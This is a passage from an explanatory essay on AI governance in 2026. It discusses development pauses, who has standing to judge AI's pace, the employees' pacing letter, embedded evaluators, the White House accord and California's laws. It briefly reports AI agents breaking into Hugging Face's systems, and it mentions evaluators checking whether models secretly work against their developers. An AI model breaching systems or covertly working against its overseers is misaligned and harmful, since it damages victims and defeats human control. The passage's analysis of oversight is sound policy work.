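The September pause covered only work on more capable models that could use tools, since these could do damage while the company was still working on them. That is a sensible rule for containing an accident, but it differs from the criterion of spillover. It lets a team go on designing a more powerful model as long as the model has no tools, and it stops a team from testing whether the most capable agents obey their limits. Anthropic's halt to external hacking evaluations also interrupted a way of finding out how dangerous its models were.

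*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a different kind of pause, in which capability research stops and safety research continues. Its reference laboratory spends the same 50% of its computing power on capability research and 5% on safety research during a rapid advance lasting 18 months. If one unit is 1% of the laboratory's monthly computing power, safety research gets 18 × 5 = 90 units in that time. A half-month pause adds 2.5 units, or about 3%, if the safety share stays the same, and 27.5 units, or about 31%, if safety research also gets the idle capability share. A short pause therefore adds roughly ten times as much computing power to safety research if the laboratory reassigns the capability share as it does if that share sits idle.

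The models already in use remain a danger during such a pause, because each extra month gives people another chance to misuse them and gives the models another chance to slip out of control. This is the state risk from the argument about speed. But the pause also lets researchers learn more before they take the next step. OpenAI tied restarting to safeguards, which is better than a fixed date. The condition would be stronger if the company had said in advance which test result would be enough.

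## Decide who has the standing to judge

OpenAI promised to end its September pause once it was confident in additional safeguards. That condition let OpenAI decide when it had been met and gave no say to Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents had broken into.

*Standing* is a person's or body's claim to have its judgement count in a decision. People arguing about standing tend to conflate three questions: who knows best, whom the decision affects, and who has the authority to bind others. OpenAI's engineers know most about its models, Hugging Face suffered the break-in, and only a government could order OpenAI to stop and punish it if it didn't.

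Knowledge doesn't give someone authority over others, though the two are easy to confuse. As the philosopher David Estlund puts it, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know that her neighbour should give up smoking, but she can't confiscate his cigarettes. Authority doesn't guarantee knowledge either, so a parliament that bans a safe vaccine may be acting within its powers and still be wrong.

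People usually need less standing to hold back than to go ahead. A company that decides not to release its own model imposes little on anyone, while a release can hurt people who never agreed to it. (A firm that sat on the only vaccine during an epidemic would be an exception.)

### Grounds for a claim

Experts have the best claim to judge when a decision depends on facts that few people can work out. In 1925, it took a physiologist to calculate how much lead a man would breathe in on a New York street. But calculation could not settle how much lead the city should accept in exchange for cheaper driving. An expert may also work with the seller, as Robert Kehoe did.

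With AI, even the factual part is uncertain. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says it is very hard to make test results informative outside the settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that nobody has worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively, and that the results get less accurate as systems get more complex.

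People affected by a decision can claim a say because they will live with the result, and they often notice harms that experts miss. But equal votes ignore how much each person has at stake. Suppose the power from the valley's dam goes to a distant city, where 100,000 households each save £1 a year. The 1,000 households in the valley would each want £500 a year to make up for losing the river. If each household has one vote, the city wins by 100 to 1, although the dam costs the valley £500,000 a year and saves the city only £100,000. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey suggest giving people power in proportion to their stakes. That would protect the valley, but someone would have to measure the stakes, and everybody would have a reason to exaggerate theirs.

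Elected governments can enforce their decisions, and the people bound by those decisions can vote them out. But voters choose a government for many reasons at once, and most of the people American AI affects can't vote in America. Elected politicians also disagree with each other. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). All three won elections, which gives them a part in procedures such as passing a law but doesn't make any one of them right.

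Those who build a technology can say that they are responsible for it. In ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, argues that a company that isn't confident in a product's safety shouldn't release it. The maker knows the product and can act fastest. This is a good reason to give makers a duty to judge carefully, but it doesn't justify making their judgement final, because they also collect the profits. In the speed-limit example, the developer accepted odds that society would have refused.

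Future people and animals may have the most at stake, but they need others to speak for them. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who can review what public bodies do and make recommendations but can't overrule them. That limit seems sensible, because future people can't dismiss a trustee who gets their interests wrong the way voters can dismiss a politician, and because self-appointed trustees reach opposite conclusions. One may want to speed up AI so that it can cure diseases, while another may want to stop it to prevent human extinction.

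### Leaving it to users and markets

Perhaps nobody needs to judge on everyone else's behalf. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people, who know things about their own circumstances that no central planner could collect. A household that hates noise can buy the quiet washing machine and its neighbour can buy the one that spins well, without the two agreeing on what progress is. People stop buying a product that disappoints them, but a committee's mistake is usually harder to escape. Markets also give a chance to inventions that experts would have rejected.

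Letting buyers judge works when they can tell whether the product does its job, bear most of its downsides themselves, and can refuse it without losing out because others accept it. Washing machines come close to meeting all three conditions. Patients can't tell whether a new pill is better than the old one, so Germany employs people to compare them. Children breathed the exhaust from the leaded petrol that motorists bought. Students used TikTok partly because everyone else did.

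If companies had to pay for the harm they do to outsiders, their prices would include some of those costs. But liability suits ordinary accidents better than catastrophes, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a firm worth £1 trillion releases a model with a 1% chance of causing £10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is £100 billion, but the firm's own expected loss is at most £10 billion, so it would have a reason to go ahead for any profit above that.

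### Ten people who mean well

The number of people who can release a technology on their own matters, even if they are all competent and want the best for the world. The unilateralist's curse, discussed earlier as a reason bans are not fully effective, is also an argument about who has the standing to judge.

Suppose a release would do more harm than good, and ten independent actors each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging it to be progress. If any of them can go ahead alone, the chance that at least one does is

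1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

If they vote, and a release needs at least six of the ten, the chance falls to

Σ C(10, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(10−k), for k from 6 to 10 ≈ 0.015%

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k actors from ten. The actors are no wiser than before, but six of them now have to make the same mistake at once.

More vetoes are not always safer. Suppose the release is good, and each actor has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it harmful. The table shows how often each rule gets each kind of case wrong.

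| Rule | A harmful release goes ahead | A good release does not |
|---|---|---|
| Any one actor may release | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Six of the ten must approve | 0.015% | 0.16% |
| All ten must approve | 1 in 10 billion | 65% |

If all ten must agree, one actor's mistake can no longer cause a harmful release, but it can block a good one. That risk may be worth taking for a virus that could kill millions, but not for a better vacuum cleaner. Some vetoes will also be self-interested, since an actor may block a rival's product for the same reason that Cologne's silk spinners would have blocked the wheel.

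The figures also hold only if the actors err independently, but experts often make the same mistake. Suppose there is a 5% chance that all ten rely on the same faulty safety test and wrongly approve. Otherwise, each errs independently about 5.3% of the time, which keeps each actor's total chance of error at 10%. The chance that at least one acts alone falls to about 45%, but the chance that a majority approves rises from 0.015% to about 5%, more than 300 times as high. If the actors always made the same mistakes, every rule would fail 10% of the time, so voting would not reduce the risk.

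AI companies hire from the same small group of researchers and often rely on the same benchmarks. Ten approvals from them are therefore worth much less than the formula suggests. One assessor with different training and assumptions may add more than five more who think alike.

### Opening up the choice

Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, has argued that governments ask experts the wrong kind of question. In *Keep it complex* (2010), he distinguishes four conditions. Under *risk*, people know what could happen and how likely it is. Under *uncertainty*, they know what could happen but can't give reliable probabilities. Under *ambiguity*, they disagree about which outcomes matter or how to describe them, as the residents of the valley do. Under *ignorance*, they don't know what could happen, as when nobody knew that refrigerants would damage the ozone layer.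 Officials like to treat all four as risk because a single number makes a decision easier to defend.

Stirling therefore wants experts to give *plural and conditional* advice, which sets out several answers and the assumptions that lead to each. Suppose the dam would bring electricity to 900 of the valley's homes and solar panels to only 750, but the panels would leave the river alone. An adviser who recommends the dam has decided, without saying so, that powering another 150 homes matters more than the river. Stirling's adviser would recommend the dam if the residents would give up the river to power those homes, and the panels if they would not. The residents could then debate whether to give up the river, which they are qualified to judge.

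Stirling also objects to describing progress as a race along a single track. If people ask only how fast to go or who is ahead, anyone who prefers a different direction looks like an enemy of technology. A country can pursue nuclear power, solar power or lower energy demand, and money spent on one often rules out another.

Plural advice can be misused. The lead industry benefited from doubt for decades, and a company that dislikes an answer can usually find an assumption that changes it. Stirling accepts that somebody still has to decide. His proposal is more convincing as a rule for what the decision-maker should see than as a way to make the decision. It also needs someone to exclude assumptions that the evidence has refuted.

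### Who studies the end of the world

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp make a related complaint about the study of existential risk. They argue that a small, unrepresentative group of researchers built the field on what Cremer and Kemp call the "techno-utopian approach", a mixture of transhumanism, longtermism and a utilitarian wish for as much well-being as possible. Some definitions of existential catastrophe from that tradition include a contested view of the good life, because they count a humanity that survives comfortably but never develops advanced technology as having suffered one.

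They recommend studying human extinction separately from the ethics of what the future should contain, and giving far more people a say in which risks to take. They worry most about drastic remedies, such as worldwide surveillance, which a few researchers might recommend after estimating that some technology could end the world. Most of the people under surveillance would have had no part in the estimate or the recommendation.

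People who care only about those now alive have plenty of reason to avoid a catastrophe, so the field's central concern could survive without longtermism. But the choice of philosophy still affects the advice. When Bostrom counted only the interests of people now alive, he found it worth accepting risks from superintelligence that would look reckless to someone weighing humanity's whole future.

Another reply is that a wider public may judge worse. Future people can't vote, and voters may neglect a danger that has never happened. Elected governments also built thousands of nuclear weapons. Cremer and Kemp answer partly by citing evidence that diverse groups can solve problems better than uniform ones, which fits the arithmetic of shared errors. Their criticism has little force against an astronomer's calculation of an asteroid's orbit, but much more against a guess about AI, where even specialists'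 estimates differ enormously. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20% chance or a 90% chance of destroying civilisation, and adds that engineers who disagreed like this about a bridge would close it.

### Asking the public

A *deliberative poll* is one way to hear from people who are neither experts nor campaigners. The organisers survey a sample of the public, give them balanced briefing papers, let them talk in small groups and question specialists, and then survey them again. The second survey shows what people think once they have had time to consider the subject.

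Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta held a deliberative exercise on AI agents in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, with results published in 2025. Participants generally favoured agents that remember past conversations and adapt to the user, provided users could see and control what the agent kept. They also preferred agents suited to their region over a single standard version. These findings are useful to designers, but Meta controlled the product, and the questions covered how agents should behave, not whether companies should build them or how quickly. Whoever chooses the questions has much of the power, even if participants answer freely.

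Ordinary surveys reach more people but give them less time to think. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. About half of the public were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 15% of the experts. Yet more than half of each group wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, and both groups were more worried that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

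A Gallup survey from the same year found that 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while about one in ten preferred faster development with fewer rules. AI researchers were more divided. In a late 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, roughly as many wanted faster progress over the next five years as wanted slower progress.

All three surveys were done before the break-ins of 2026, which may have changed people's minds. They are weak evidence of how dangerous AI is, since few respondents could know, but better evidence of how much risk people are willing to accept, a question on which experts have no special authority.

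### Four claims over AI in 2026

In 2026, employees, executives, the White House and state legislators all claimed standing to judge the pace or safety of AI. The table shows the situation in early December.

| | Who judges | By what criterion | With what power | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier", July | Nobody yet; employees ask the US government to help build the means | Whether AI outruns people's ability to understand or control it | None | The White House has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China |
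| Embedded evaluators, September | Outside groups that the companies choose | Whether a company keeps its safety commitments and its models behave | To look, and to publish with redactions | METR works inside Anthropic; OpenAI has agreements with four groups |
| White House accord, September | Each company's own team, its auditor and a committee of its board | Whether its controls work "as intended" | None in law | Companies are to hire auditors by 31 December |
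| California's SB 53 | The state's attorney general | Whether a company publishes and follows a safety plan and reports serious incidents | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |

### The employees' letter

The letter's signatories wrote that AI capabilities might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control them, and that society "may need the option to buy time". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger thezvi, who reprints and supports the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this restraint allowed people who disagree about whether a slowdown is necessary to sign.

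They do disagree. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know whether or when anyone would need to slow AI, but that it would be negligent not to have a plan. His colleague Leo Gao wrote that people must coordinate a slowdown "to survive". Soares, who didn't write as a signatory, complained that the wording played down the danger.

The copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) shows 1,134 signatures on 28 July, 267 of them anonymous. The total soon reached 1,224. Figures quoted by thezvi, which are rough because they rely on LinkedIn employee counts, show that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's and DeepMind's, or about 4% of the three together. That is too few to represent the workforce, and those who didn't sign may have disagreed, feared for their jobs or never seen the letter. But the signers included Anthropic's chief executive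 and OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed the letter. It is valuable as testimony from people who can see unreleased models.

They had a reason to ask for a government's help. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies that increasingly agree a slowdown may be necessary, though each would lose too much by slowing down alone. This resembles the case of the trading firms and their faster links. It differs from the unilateralist's curse because every company could judge correctly that development is too fast and still not slow down. A rule that binds all of them might solve this problem, but better judgement won't.

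The signatories, then, mostly claimed knowledge and left authority to others. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said that decisions about pace should come from democratic processes, and that those are impossible if the public and policymakers lack information. The letter sets no threshold for acting, so two governments could accept all of it and never agree that the time had come. It also addresses only speed, so Stirling might object that it leaves the choice of direction with the companies.

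Officials already had some power to act. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of one of its models after officials examined its capabilities. Agreeing on a pace for the whole industry is harder. Trump rejected a slowdown in September, and Alberto reports that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the idea an attempt to curb China's AI development.

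### Amodei and the embedded evaluators

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further than the letter in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote in September that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" because AI was speeding up its own development and because a more capable swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that democratic countries set common limits, and that those countries then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he didn't want to wait for legislation because passing laws takes time and AI is advancing quickly.

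*Embedded evaluators* work inside a company with roughly the same access as an employee. They check whether the company keeps its promises, report incidents and assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), a political communication scholar, replies that bank supervisors have power because the government requires banks to admit them and can fine banks that misbehave. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. If Anthropic offers entry-level staff around $400,000 and an evaluator earns $80,000 for similar work, the evaluator will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. If evaluators earn as much as the staff, the money will probably come from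 people with an interest in the company. Karpf compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the fraudulent energy company Enron.

The first arrangements gave some support to the critics' case. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators had published an open letter opposing such commercial ties. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the negotiations, who said that until early October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic disputed that this described all its talks, and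 OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve full reports.

The terms then improved. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, got Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it hides. Other evaluators have less freedom, and those on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its approval to publish.

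A separate METR study shows the value and limits of outside access. METR reported in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. This was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive was asking everyone to slow down, so it is some evidence against Karpf's prediction of capture. But Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the company had redacted a lot and that this made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his defence that the missing details could show others how to go faster. That may well be true, but an outsider has no way to tell. METR also had no power to make Anthropic slow down.

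OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi praises the choice of groups but says the access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

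On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out five principles for legislation, covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing. Government agencies or licensed third parties would run the compulsory tests, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The law could block the training or use of a model if its capabilities passed set limits without matching improvements in safety. No one could use a powerful new model to improve its successors until 60 to 90 days had passed.

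This answers much of Karpf's objection, because it would give the final decision to somebody outside the company. Amodei wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. In the meantime, Anthropic has made two decisions that it can reverse whenever it likes. It plans to try a 14-day wait, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants in law, and it has postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

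The proposals leave the hardest part open. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asks who would audit the risk assessments and decide whether they were good enough, and doubts that anyone could write a requirement that an unwilling company couldn't game. Casar and Sanders object to the whole approach because they want a ban on superintelligence, while Amodei considers even a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are the benefits of AI, his belief that people can build it safely, and the danger that authoritarian states would develop it first. His company's engineers may be the best people to ask whether AI can be built safely, but they have no better claim than anyone else to decide how much risk the benefits are worth.

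### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump signed a one-page accord with Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and assign a board committee to oversee all this.

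The outside auditor is to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This is a narrower test than whether a model makes anything better. A company's controls can operate perfectly even if it intends to release something that most people would consider too dangerous. The accord also creates no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so six companies could each pass a different test.

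Supporters can fairly say that the accord got every major American developer to accept outside review, and that its text allows the commitments to become law later. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, at a later meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire their auditors by the end of the month. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and their board committees "will aim to" meet by that date.

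*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the approach as light regulation. Trump called it "self-policing". His new interagency Super Intelligence Force has 120 days from 4 October, until the beginning of February, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The accord provides no penalty for a company that misses a deadline before then.

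### State laws and the people who audit

American states have gone further than the federal government in making AI safety rules compulsory. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), lawmakers responsible for three such laws called the summer's incidents a warning. These lawmakers can claim authority that neither Amodei nor his employees have, though only within their own states.

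SB 53 lets companies decide much of what it requires of them, because each developer writes the plan it has to follow. thezvi complains that Anthropic already keeps one framework for the law and another that it takes more seriously. A vague plan is also easier to obey than a demanding one, so the law could penalise a careful company for breaking an ambitious promise but not a careless company that promised little.

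State senator Jerry McNerney introduced another California bill, SB 813, in 2025. In its original form, it would instead have had the attorney general license private bodies to set standards and certify AI developers against them. Certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits over harm caused by their models. Supporters hoped that these specialised bodies would keep up with the technology better than a legislature could, while the state kept the power to withdraw their licences.

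Developers may shop for the easiest certificate. Suppose a strict body passes 60% of models and a lenient one passes 90%. If both certificates give the same legal protection, developers have good reason to choose the lenient body, and the strict one must relax its standards or lose customers. To prevent this, the state needs enough expertise of its own to tell a lenient certifier from one whose clients happen to be careful. The protection from lawsuits makes the problem worse, because people injured by a certified model could lose part of their claim even though they had no say in the choice of certifier. Amodei's proposal avoids this by keeping companies liable even when they comply with the new rules.

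A related proposal is a public register of auditors. AB 1405, also from 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state before carrying out audits that state law requires, and would let the public report them for misconduct. A register can't make auditors competent, but it would show who had audited whom, and people would know where to complain if an auditor such as Faculty or METR approved a model that later caused a disaster.
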